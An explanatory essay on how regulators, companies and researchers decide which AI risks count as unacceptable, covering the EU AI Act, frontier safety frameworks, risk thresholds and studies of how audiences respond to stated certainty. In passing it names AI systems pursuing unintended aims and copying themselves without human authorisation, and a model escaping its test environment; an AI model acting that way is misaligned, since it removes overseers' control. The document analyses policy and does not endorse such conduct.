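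The Act calls these practices unacceptable in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, rather than in Article 5. There, the legislators refer to "unacceptable AI practices" and explain that such practices conflict with values such as human dignity, freedom and equality, so a reader can see that they made a value judgement. This is easier to miss in a diagram of the Act's risk levels, where "unacceptable" can look like the top of a measured scale.

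The exceptions also show that the legislators weighed the risks of a system against its purpose. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the intrusion on workers' rights is still excessive in the permitted cases, and that only the purpose distinguishes them from the banned ones. If they are right, the same risk can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the employer's purpose. But the legislators may also have thought that medical use does less harm, because a doctor is less likely than a manager to punish someone for being angry. In that case, the exception rests partly on a different estimate of the risk.

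Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the legislators can't have compared only expected harm, since the restrictions on live facial recognition apply however unlikely a particular use is to hurt anybody. They call the Act's approach "severity-first". For example, if one system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a harm that officials rated at 1,000, and another had a 1 in 2 chance of causing a harm rated at 1, their expected harms would be 0.1 and 0.5. An official who ranked systems by expected harm would deal with the second system first. An official who first set aside every harm rated below 100 would look only at the first system. Both would be using the figures correctly, but they would disagree about how much a small probability should count in a system's favour.

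Legislators can also change the list. In July 2026 they adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the regulation adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. From then on, someone who says that software for making such material poses an unacceptable risk may be reporting the law as well as making a moral claim.

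### How much risk may remain

High-risk systems include many that affect people's access to jobs, education and essential services. Article 9(5) of the Act requires their providers, the companies that develop them or put them on the market, to take enough precautions that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". Residual risk is the risk that remains after these precautions. The wording requires somebody to make a judgement but doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

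The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, also required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, call this unworkable, because a provider can always add one more safeguard. They cite the example of medical devices, where the Commission had insisted that the same phrase left no room for economic considerations. Certification bodies then reported that it was unclear when manufacturers should stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised their clients to keep weighing costs but in a separate document. The stricter wording had not stopped manufacturers from making trade-offs, and it gave them a reason to hide them.

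Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's version, which would have required providers to show that the remaining risk was "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Courts have long judged reasonableness in negligence cases. In common-law countries, they consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, what a precaution would cost, and how much it would reduce the activity's usefulness. A speed limit of 5 km an hour would save many lives, but hardly anybody thinks drivers are unreasonable for going faster. Under this approach, a system could also be unacceptable even after its provider had taken every possible precaution, if the remaining risk was too great for the benefits.

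One objection is that "reasonable" lets people disagree about how much each factor should count, and that companies will tend to resolve doubts in the cheapest way. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that this is a serious problem. They suggest giving safety more weight than cost, as British regulators do when they require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". They also suggest involving regulators and the people a system affects, and quote the Commission's statement from 2000 that judging an acceptable level of risk is "an eminently political responsibility".

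The final Act is a compromise. Providers must reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" (the Parliament's phrase), but only those risks that better design or information can reasonably reduce (the Council's limit). The remaining risk must be "judged" acceptable, without the qualifier "reasonably". Providers therefore have to make a judgement, but Article 9 doesn't specify how to weigh a safer system against a cheaper or more useful one. The Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

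### Thresholds for violations of rights

Technical standards will probably answer some of these questions, since a provider that follows an approved standard can presume it has met the Act's requirements. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, object that standards bodies have no democratic mandate to set limits on violations of people's rights. They add that if the standards cover only procedure, providers set the limits themselves. A company would then be weighing other people's rights against its own profits, whereas a court normally has to find that an interference with someone's rights serves a public interest before allowing it.

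Orwat and colleagues wrote about the Commission's draft, but the enacted Act still leaves much to standards and providers. Some delegation is hard to avoid because legislators can't set an error rate for every product, but they could set limits for the most serious uses or require providers to publish the limits they choose.

Suppose a company sells software that predicts which prisoners will commit another crime. A prisoner wrongly labelled dangerous may stay in prison needlessly, while one wrongly labelled safe may hurt somebody. For a given quality of prediction, the company can usually make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. Orwat and colleagues note that doctors usually worry more about missing an illness, while criminal courts worry more about convicting the innocent, so no single balance between the two errors would suit both. The company can measure how often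 its software makes each mistake, but it can't determine from those measurements which balance is right.

They contrast this with chemicals at work, where research can help identify the exposure at which harm begins. They argue that research can also reveal what causes discrimination by AI, but not how much discrimination to accept. The contrast is weaker than it looks, since OSHA and its critics could have agreed on exactly how many workers benzene would kill and still disagreed about how many deaths were too many.

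Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether violations of rights should be placed on a scale at all. Orwat and colleagues think human dignity must not be traded against other things, and that accepting an error rate for the prison software would mean accepting that some people will lose their freedom unjustly. Gasiola and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that courts already measure how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate. An EU court even ordered the Commission to pay someone €400 for unlawfully transferring their personal data. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking violations by seriousness, which can be done without putting a price on free speech. A ranking would help officials treat similar cases alike, but they would still have to decide how serious a violation must be to count as unacceptable.

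### Risk hacking

Providers also help decide how the law classifies their systems. A system on the Act's list of high-risk uses can be exempt from the requirements if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the Commission has not published a method for calculating it. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this allows "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses whichever interpretation puts its system in a lower category.

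People can make the same risk look small or large by choosing the event that suits their case. Suppose one conversation in a million with a chatbot leads to serious harm, and people have ten million conversations with it each year. The provider can truthfully report that the probability of serious harm is 0.0001 per cent per conversation, while a critic can just as truthfully report that the probability of at least one serious harm during the year is over 99.99 per cent.

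Another way is to avoid collecting evidence. If the provider tests 1,000 conversations, finds no harm and treats the observed frequency as the probability, it can report a probability of zero. But even if the true rate were 3 in 1,000, about one such test in twenty would find no harm, and ten million conversations at that rate would cause about 30,000 harms. The fewer conversations the provider tests, the more likely it is to find no harm.

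Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers have an incentive to do this, but they give no examples of providers who have. They suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. This would make it harder for providers to report only the most convenient figure, although regulators would still have to decide which figure matters. A regulator who wanted to control a harmless product could also choose the interpretation that makes it look most dangerous, so providers could reasonably ask for protection too.

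### Thresholds for frontier models

Companies have even more say over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the companies adequately reduced them. The word "deemed" rightly implies that somebody has to make this judgement. The companies were to make it themselves, with input from their home governments where appropriate. They could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways.

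Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold and recommend a different use for each.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The amount of computation used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations, above which the EU classifies a model as posing "systemic risk" | To pick out models that need a closer look |
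| Capability threshold | What the model can do | The model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon | To trigger extra safeguards or a pause |
| Risk threshold | How likely and how severe the harm is | The model may add at most 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a biological attack | To help set capability thresholds, and as one consideration in decisions |

A risk threshold is a limit on risk, like the 1 in 100,000 that the residents below the dam insisted on. Companies use capability thresholds as a substitute because they find it easier to test what a model can do than to estimate how much harm will result. The harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

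Koessler and colleagues propose that a company should first choose a risk threshold, then trace how a model could lead to harm and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the threshold. In an invented case, a company uses the limit in the last row of the table. Its analysts expect that 20 groups a year would attempt an attack with the model's help, and that a model able to guide beginners would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 2,000. Without safeguards, such a model would add about 1 in 100 to the yearly chance of a successful attack, which is a hundred times the limit. The company therefore makes the ability to guide beginners its capability threshold. It will release a model with this ability only if safeguards remove 99 per cent of the added risk.

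If the analysts later learn that only two groups a year would try, safeguards that remove 90 per cent would be enough. An outsider who sees only the capability threshold can't tell whether she disagrees with the company's estimates or with its limit.

Koessler and colleagues observe that companies seem to focus on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is. A capability threshold set this way can be too strict, for example if nobody who wants to build a weapon can get access to the model. People who want faster development therefore have as much reason as cautious people to ask companies for an explicit risk threshold.

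Setting an explicit limit before testing a model also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and so avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a worse one. The main objection is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. A strict limit might also tempt companies to produce low estimates. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

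Another drawback of risk thresholds, according to Koessler and colleagues, is that anyone who sets one has to make difficult moral choices about how to weigh harms against benefits and how much to spend on safety. This is a poor reason to prefer capability thresholds, because a company that uses those makes the same choices without stating them. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set the limits.

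### What companies have committed themselves to

Twelve companies had published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria, many from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent and OpenAI's was second at 33 per cent. Google DeepMind's scored 20 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

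The companies did especially badly on stating how much risk they would accept. Meta scored highest, with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13, and most of the others got less than 10. Several companies described outcomes they wanted to prevent. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI used a figure of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion for some kinds of misuse. But none of the twelve stated the highest probability it would accept for any such outcome.

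OpenAI's framework shows that a company can be precise about capabilities without being precise about risk. A model would reach its threshold for speeding up AI research by producing a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Independent researchers could in principle check whether this had happened, but they could not infer from the threshold what chance of catastrophe OpenAI would tolerate.

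Google DeepMind tied its "critical capability levels" to a "heightened risk of severe harm", a phrase it did not define. It declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because it regarded its thresholds for that risk as exploratory. This is at least candid, and a company that doesn't know how to measure a danger may mislead people more by publishing a precise limit than by admitting that it has none. But without acceptance criteria, outsiders have no standard by which to object if the company goes ahead.

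Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign in the frameworks that companies had asked outside experts or the public how much risk would be acceptable. Many of the commitments were also optional in practice, since companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as a pause. A company that says it will act if a risk becomes "unacceptable" commits itself to very little if only it can decide when that has happened, though readers may take the statement for a firm promise.

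There are reasons for some caution about the scores. The study assessed written commitments rather than conduct, so all twelve companies could have raised their scores considerably by writing more detailed documents, even if they behaved no differently. The scorers work for SaferAI, which helped draft one of the frameworks and develop the standard they used. The criteria also favour companies that take the full range of catastrophic risks seriously. Cohere, which came last with 8 per cent, left out the risk that AI systems might act or copy themselves without human control, arguing that research into how likely this is remains immature. A sceptic could see that omission as good judgement rather than bad risk management.

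Companies also change their frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had published their scores. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The risk it will accept now depends partly on what other companies do. One defence of this change is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if less careful ones continue. A critic can reply that every company could use this argument, and then none would pause.

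### The EU's code of practice

Companies whose models pose systemic risk can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice that the Commission published in 2025. A company that signs it has to write down its criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable, apply them, and explain its reasons for releasing a model. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards until the risk is acceptable or hold the model back. The code is therefore clearer than most of the frameworks that acceptance is a separate step somebody has to justify. But the company still chooses the criteria, whereas in aviation a regulator decides how rare a catastrophic failure has to be.

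The code also requires a safety margin. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the margin has to allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, for improvements after testing, and for users who get round the safeguards. If tests suggest a risk of 1 in 20,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, a company with a fivefold margin would have to treat the risk as too high. The width of the margin depends partly on facts about how wrong such tests tend to be and partly on how bad a mistake would be, as with Rudner's drug and belt buckles. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave the margin out.

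Neither the code nor the frameworks solve the problem of judging a model's risks together. Companies usually assess risks one at a time, so a model might pass separate tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation even if its combined risk is too high. With ten independent risks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 in 100. Risks are harder to add up when the harms are as different as mass death and discrimination. Some industries allow a new risk if their engineers have reduced another by at least as much. But it is not obvious that a company should be allowed to offset a greater danger of biological attack by making its chatbot less biased.

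### Marginal risk

Many companies now assess a model's marginal risk, which is how much risk it would add, rather than the total risk. The result depends on what they compare the model with. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers have used baselines including what people can do without AI, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

The question is sensible. If anybody can find the same dangerous instructions in a library, a company prevents very little harm by stopping its model from repeating them, and may make the model less useful to honest chemists. A sceptic about AI risk can also point out that a frightening demonstration proves little if the user could have done the same with a search engine.

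A limit on how much risk each new model may add can fail if the baseline moves with each release. Suppose each model may be up to 10 per cent riskier than the one before, and every company uses the full allowance. After 20 releases, the risk is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times its starting level, even though every company stayed within the limit. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

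Comparisons with competitors can go wrong even without a long series of releases. Two companies might have equally dangerous models, either of which would be enough for a terrorist. Each company reasons that it adds no risk as long as the other's model is available, so both release their models. Each may be right about its own contribution, but the terrorist would have had neither model if both companies had held back. To prevent this, somebody has to set a limit on the total risk as well as on each addition, and no single company can do that.

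Competition can also change how much risk a company is willing to take, even when its estimate of the risk stays the same. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI products, to avoid falling behind OpenAI. They accept that Google's earlier limit may have been too strict for the public interest, but they object that Google changed it for a commercial reason, which is no evidence that the new limit was better.

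### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

American state legislators have tried to set a general standard for catastrophic risk without specifying a probability. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release certain large models if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

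Calling a risk "unreasonable" is as much a value judgement as calling it "unacceptable", but courts have a procedure for reviewing what is reasonable. Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk first, and a court could later have reviewed and overruled that judgement, much as courts can when a patient sues a surgeon. A developer could fairly object that surgeons have centuries of cases to learn from, whereas nobody had yet ruled on how much risk of an AI catastrophe is reasonable. A supporter could answer that this uncertainty would encourage developers to be careful, though it might also discourage them from releasing useful models.

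New York's legislators used the same phrase in the version of the RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments removed the ban. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows another Californian law, SB 53 of 2025, and relies on disclosure.

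SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This definition determines which risks a company must address but doesn't limit how much of them it may impose. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law therefore gives companies some reason to keep their commitments, but also some reason to commit to less, since a company with a vague framework may be less exposed to fines than one that has set a definite limit.

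People who want faster development may welcome the change from bans to disclosure because they think nobody could apply the old standard in advance, while those who fear a catastrophe may think it leaves the most important decision to the companies. Neither state's legislators have decided how much catastrophic risk is too much.

### The call for red lines

Some campaigners want governments to make that decision together. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits to prevent "universally unacceptable risks". More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers. The organisers' examples of possible red lines include giving AI systems control over the launch of nuclear weapons and deploying systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation.

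Unlike a risk threshold, a red line forbids a type of action whatever the estimated probability of harm. Inspectors may find it easier to establish whether a government has connected an AI system to its missiles than whether the yearly chance of an accidental launch exceeds 1 in 100,000. The drawback is that if new evidence suggests an action is safer than people feared, it stays forbidden unless governments agree to move the red line.

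"Universally unacceptable" combines a value judgement, that a risk is unacceptable, with a factual claim, that everybody finds it unacceptable. Surveys or votes could test the factual claim. It is plausible for a nuclear launch that no human ordered, but less plausible for self-improving AI systems, which some people regard as the quickest route to new medicines. If "universally" instead means that such risks would be unacceptable whoever imposed them, the signatories are making a moral claim that could be true even if many people reject it.

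Governments might also agree that a risk is unacceptable but fail to agree on a treaty, because each suspects the others will cheat or because they define the forbidden systems differently. At the start of October 2026, less than three months before the deadline, they had not concluded the agreement the signatories asked for.

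## How audiences respond when judgements are stated as settled facts

Campaigners who call a risk "universally unacceptable" presumably hope that strong wording will persuade governments to act. Speakers who use such wording may overstate how certain an estimate is, as the dam's engineers would if they announced a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure without mentioning the untested model behind it. They may also present a value judgement as a finding, as a resident would if she said science had shown the dam to be unacceptable. People can do one without the other. For example, the residents could describe the engineers' doubts accurately and still insist that anyone who rejects their limit is ignorant.

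Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on statements of certainty, mostly about vaccines, official statistics and witnesses in court. They have studied value judgements presented as findings much less, and mostly indirectly. Very little of this research concerns AI, and applying it to arguments about catastrophe requires a further inference.

### Admitting uncertainty about a number

Many experts fear they will lose the public's trust if they admit they are unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020) tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some readers of the unemployment text saw only the estimate, 1,484,000. Others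 also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read instead that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The researchers measured the effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. If d is 0.2, a person picked at random from the higher-scoring group outscores a person picked at random from the other group about 56 per cent of the time. If d is 0.8, this happens about 71 per cent of the time. The pooled results of the four online experiments, compared with giving the estimate alone, were as follows.

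| | Range in numbers | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers who saw a range trusted the source about as much as readers who saw no uncertainty. Stating the uncertainty in words reduced trust more, perhaps because readers had to imagine how far off the figure might be. An honest communicator should want some loss of trust in the number itself, since a reader who relies a little less on a figure that could be 70,000 too high has understood the uncertainty.

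The unemployment range was narrow, about 5 per cent either side of the estimate. Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary far more, but van der Bles and her colleagues also tested a very wide range. In their third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, and some also read that the true fall could be anywhere between 17,000 and 215,000. Seeing the range did not significantly reduce their trust in the number. Others saw the same information as "116,000 (±99,000)" and trusted the number less (d of about 0.35), so small choices of format can matter. Adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also didn't make readers think the figure was less certain.

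The fourth experiment used a more divisive subject, migration from the European Union. People hostile to immigration trusted the official figure less to begin with, but they reacted to a statement of uncertainty the same way everyone else did. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers of a real news story answered questions about it. Those who had read that unemployment was 3.9 per cent "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted the figure and the statisticians no less than those who had read 3.9 per cent alone.

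Larger studies have had similar results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested responses to Covid-19 statistics among 10,519 people and found that a numerical range may slightly lower trust in the number but not in its source. According to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, the participants came from 12 countries, and vague wording lowered their trust in both the number and its source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 experiments, 23 of which had found no effect either way, and found no overall effect on trust in the source.

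These results are reassuring for speakers who want to admit doubt, but they are weaker evidence about speakers who claim certainty. Dries and her colleagues point out that the comparison group read a message claiming certainty in some studies and a message that simply left uncertainty out in others. The pooled result combines the two, although saying "the chance is 10 per cent" is different from saying "the chance is definitely 10 per cent". Most of the communicators were also fictitious, so readers had no history with them. Van der Bles and her colleagues deliberately studied uncertainty about present facts, whereas a forecast of AI catastrophe is about the future, where people already expect some doubt.

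### When the uncertainty is a disagreement

A speaker on AI risk usually can't give a clear margin of error, because the main reason for doubt is that experts disagree. Audiences seem to respond less well to disagreement among experts than to a margin of error.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles. When scientists admitted gaps in their knowledge, audiences found them slightly more credible (d = 0.09). But reports of disagreement made people's attitudes slightly less favourable (d = −0.12), and so did technical uncertainty such as error ranges (d = −0.15). These effects are tiny, though they support the fear that hedging weakens a message, even if it can make the speaker more credible.

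*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which people received one of two messages, both of which left open whether aluminium is linked to Alzheimer's disease. People told that half of experts saw a link and the other half denied it tended to find the source less trustworthy than people told that all the experts agreed the matter was uncertain.

It may also matter who admits the doubt. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which students read news stories about cancer research, such as work on whether lycopene, a pigment in tomatoes, can prevent prostate cancer. When the scientist who had done the research pointed out its limitations, readers trusted both him and the journalist more and thought him no less expert. In a later study by the same group, however, people expressed more trust when the caveats came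 from researchers not involved in the work. The safest conclusion is that caveats did not make the scientists look incompetent.

Audiences also differ in how much doubt they want. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough?*, had Americans read journalism that portrayed brain imaging as either full of uncertainty or close to a breakthrough. They suggest that trust may depend on whether the scientists' uncertainty matches what knowledgeable readers can tolerate. If so, a forecast with wide margins might reassure machine-learning researchers but annoy a minister who has to make a decision soon.

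### Confident speakers who turn out to be wrong

People tend to believe confident speakers more than doubtful ones, until they learn that the speaker has made a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues, reports two experiments in which people judged witnesses in invented court cases. Jarrett (2007) describes them in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript. Those whose witness was absolutely sure believed her more than those whose witness admitted doubt, but among the half who learned that the witness had got a time wrong by an hour and a half, the confident witness was less credible. In the second, 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident. They preferred the confident one until they learned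 that both had made a mistake about something else that day, and then they preferred the other.

The first experiment split 48 students into four groups of only about a dozen each, so the second matters more. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people use confidence as a clue to accuracy only when they have no better evidence. Once they can compare a speaker's confidence with her record, they ask whether she was justified in believing what she said.

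In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues reported a large exception. They asked 444 people to choose a partner for a task recognising emotions in photographs, with a chance to win $50. One candidate was confident about his score in a practice round, and the other expected to have done badly. Half read the candidates' written claims. The rest watched videos in which the confident man said nothing about his score but sprawled across the neighbouring chairs and spoke boldly, while the cautious one looked down and mumbled. Everyone then learned that both men had scored below average.

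| How the candidate showed confidence | Advantage over the cautious candidate at first (d) | Advantage after both scored badly (d) |
|---|---|---|
| In words | 0.90 | −0.29 |
| In posture and voice | 0.75 | 0.28 |

People punished the candidate who had made a claim they could check, but 67 per cent still chose the one who had shown confidence only through his manner as their partner. Tenney and her colleagues attribute this to "plausible deniability", since nobody could say exactly what he had been confident about. When they tied a candidate's confident manner clearly to his score, he lost the protection of that deniability. The cautious candidate had correctly predicted a below-average score, so the results are not evidence that people reward vagueness.

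Experiments on vaccines show something similar when the speaker is a government. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that some experts think officials overstated their confidence during the Covid-19 pandemic and lost trust when the evidence changed. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 328 British adults in November 2020, before people knew how well the real vaccines worked. Half read an announcement that a vaccine was 60 per cent effective and would significantly reduce infections. The rest read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer to 40 per cent.

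Before the correction, readers of the certain and cautious announcements trusted the official equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. Afterwards, both groups trusted her less, but trust and willingness to be vaccinated fell further among those who had read the certain version (d = 0.34 for both). The cautious official was also wrong, because 40 per cent lies outside her range, but she seems to have lost less trust because she had warned people that she might be wrong. However, the announcements differed in other ways, including the promise to lift restrictions, so part of the larger drop may have been a response to a broken promise rather than to false precision.

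*When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, used a similar design with 800 people, who read a fictitious health authority's statement that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. When evidence of a link emerged, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty. Findings in other fields are less consistent. Batteux and her colleagues cite one study in which people blamed intelligence analysts less for an attack if the analysts' forecasts had expressed uncertainty, and another, on geological forecasts, in which expressing uncertainty made no difference after an unlikely event occurred. They also cite a study of an imaginary pandemic in which an official who said "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be" got less trust and fewer willing patients from the start.

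People also report this effect in themselves. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Of these, 265 said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61 per cent of those 265 felt somebody had left out key information. But people are not always good at identifying why they distrust something, and those who already disliked the vaccines had a motive to blame the scientists and politicians.

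How audiences respond to overstated claims about AI depends a good deal on whether the claims can be shown to be wrong. If an activist says that a named model will cause a disaster by the end of 2026, or an executive says that it cannot possibly escape its test environment, events can refute the claim within months. A forecast of extinction is much harder to refute, and no event could refute the residents' limit for the dam. If Tenney and her colleagues are right about deniability, a speaker who presents such a limit as a fact may keep the benefit of sounding sure and never be penalised for it. That is a guess based on experiments about test scores, but it is a reason not to assume that audiences will penalise this kind of overstatement on their own.

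A careful speaker also can't be sure that her caveats will reach anyone. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article through a chain of 100 AI agents, each of which had to share the important parts with the next. On average, about nine of 26 pieces of information survived. Names and places lasted, while hedges and supporting details disappeared, mostly within the first 20 steps. Human readers nonetheless rated text that had been through such chains as more credible than the originals. However, few news stories pass through 100 AI agents, and texts that began with too much certainty also drifted towards moderate confidence, so the process could soften alarmist claims as well as harden cautious ones.

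### Whether people notice a value judgement

Even if every figure were exact, the residents' claim that science has shown the dam to be unacceptable could still mislead anyone who didn't notice that it contains a value judgement, and many people might not. In *Fact-opinion differentiation* (2024), the political scientists Matthew Mettler and Jeffery Mondak report a survey in which about 2,500 Americans sorted 12 statements into facts and opinions. Nearly 46 per cent did no better than chance. The more people disliked the other party, the more they tended to wrongly class their own side's statements as facts and their opponents' as opinions.

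Mettler and Mondak count a statement as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, and as opinion if it depends on personal values and preferences. A moral realist would object that this leaves no room for true value judgements. Still, the survey suggests that a listener who agrees with the residents may take "unacceptable" as a statement of fact, while one who sides with the owner takes it as an expression of attitude, however the residents word it.

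People treat some moral claims as more factual than others. In *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008), Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked students whether various statements were true, false or matters of opinion, and whether, if someone disagreed with them, one of the two must be mistaken. The students treated ethical statements as almost as objective as scientific ones and far more objective than matters of taste, but their answers varied a great deal between ethical issues. Most thought there was a fact about whether it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for a holiday, and far fewer thought so about abortion.

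Goodwin and Darley's later paper, *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others?* (2012), reports that people see a moral belief as more objective when they think others share it. Calling a risk "universally unacceptable" may therefore make that judgement seem more like a fact, because it claims that everyone agrees. Goodwin and Darley also found that people who regarded a moral belief as objective were less tolerant of someone who disagreed. This is a correlation, and causation could run in either direction. People who can't tolerate an opinion may decide for that reason that it is factually wrong.

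In *The Influence of Social Interaction on Intuitions of Objectivity and Subjectivity*, Matthew Fisher and colleagues (2017) had pairs of people discuss political questions online, telling some to argue to win and others to argue to learn. Those arguing to win became more inclined than the others to think the question had one correct answer. People mostly argue about AI policy to win, so some speakers may state their limits on risk as facts because arguing has made those limits feel like facts.

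There is also evidence that belief in moral facts has a useful effect. In *Moral realism as moral motivation* (2013), Liane Young and A. J. Durwin describe canvassers who asked passers-by a question before requesting a donation to charity. People asked a question suggesting that some things are simply right or wrong were about twice as likely to give as people asked one suggesting that morality is relative, or people asked neither. A campaigner could take this as a reason to speak of moral facts. However, the study was small and covered only one kind of behaviour, and the canvassers did not have to persuade opponents, since few passers-by object to charity.

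### Moral arguments and compromise

Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) found that a message can persuade people and still make an agreement harder to reach. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes; Nonmoral Frames Are Persuasive and De-Moralize Attitudes* reports their three experiments, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults, which tested arguments against crime surveillance software and hiring algorithms. Some participants read moral arguments, some read practical arguments, such as those about cost, and some read neither.

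Both the moral and the practical arguments turned people against the technologies. People who read the moral arguments came to see their attitude as more of a moral matter and were less willing to compromise, while those who read the practical ones came to see theirs as less of a moral matter. An exploratory analysis suggests that anger and disgust may explain the shift among readers of the moral arguments.

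This is the experimental evidence closest in subject to AI policy, and it presents campaigners with a choice. A campaigner who wants a ban on launching nuclear weapons without human authorisation may be glad to have supporters who won't bargain, but one who wants governments to agree on a limit between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 will need people who can accept a figure other than their own. Advocates of faster development face the same choice when they say that delay kills patients.

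However, a moral argument differs from a value judgement presented as a finding. Someone can say "I think this is wrong, and here is why" without suggesting that any study has proved it. The experiments show what happens when people think about a technology in moral terms, but not whether admitting that those terms are a matter of judgement would help or hurt.

### Telling people they have to agree

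Reactance is psychologists' term for the resistance people feel when a message seems to take away their freedom to decide. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen (2005), in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication*, gave students messages about flossing their teeth and about drinking less alcohol. In the forceful alcohol message, students read that any reasonable person had to agree there was a serious problem on campus, and that they had to be part of the solution. The milder version made the same case but left the decision to them. Students who felt a message threatened their freedom became angrier and thought of more objections, which made them less favourable to the advice.

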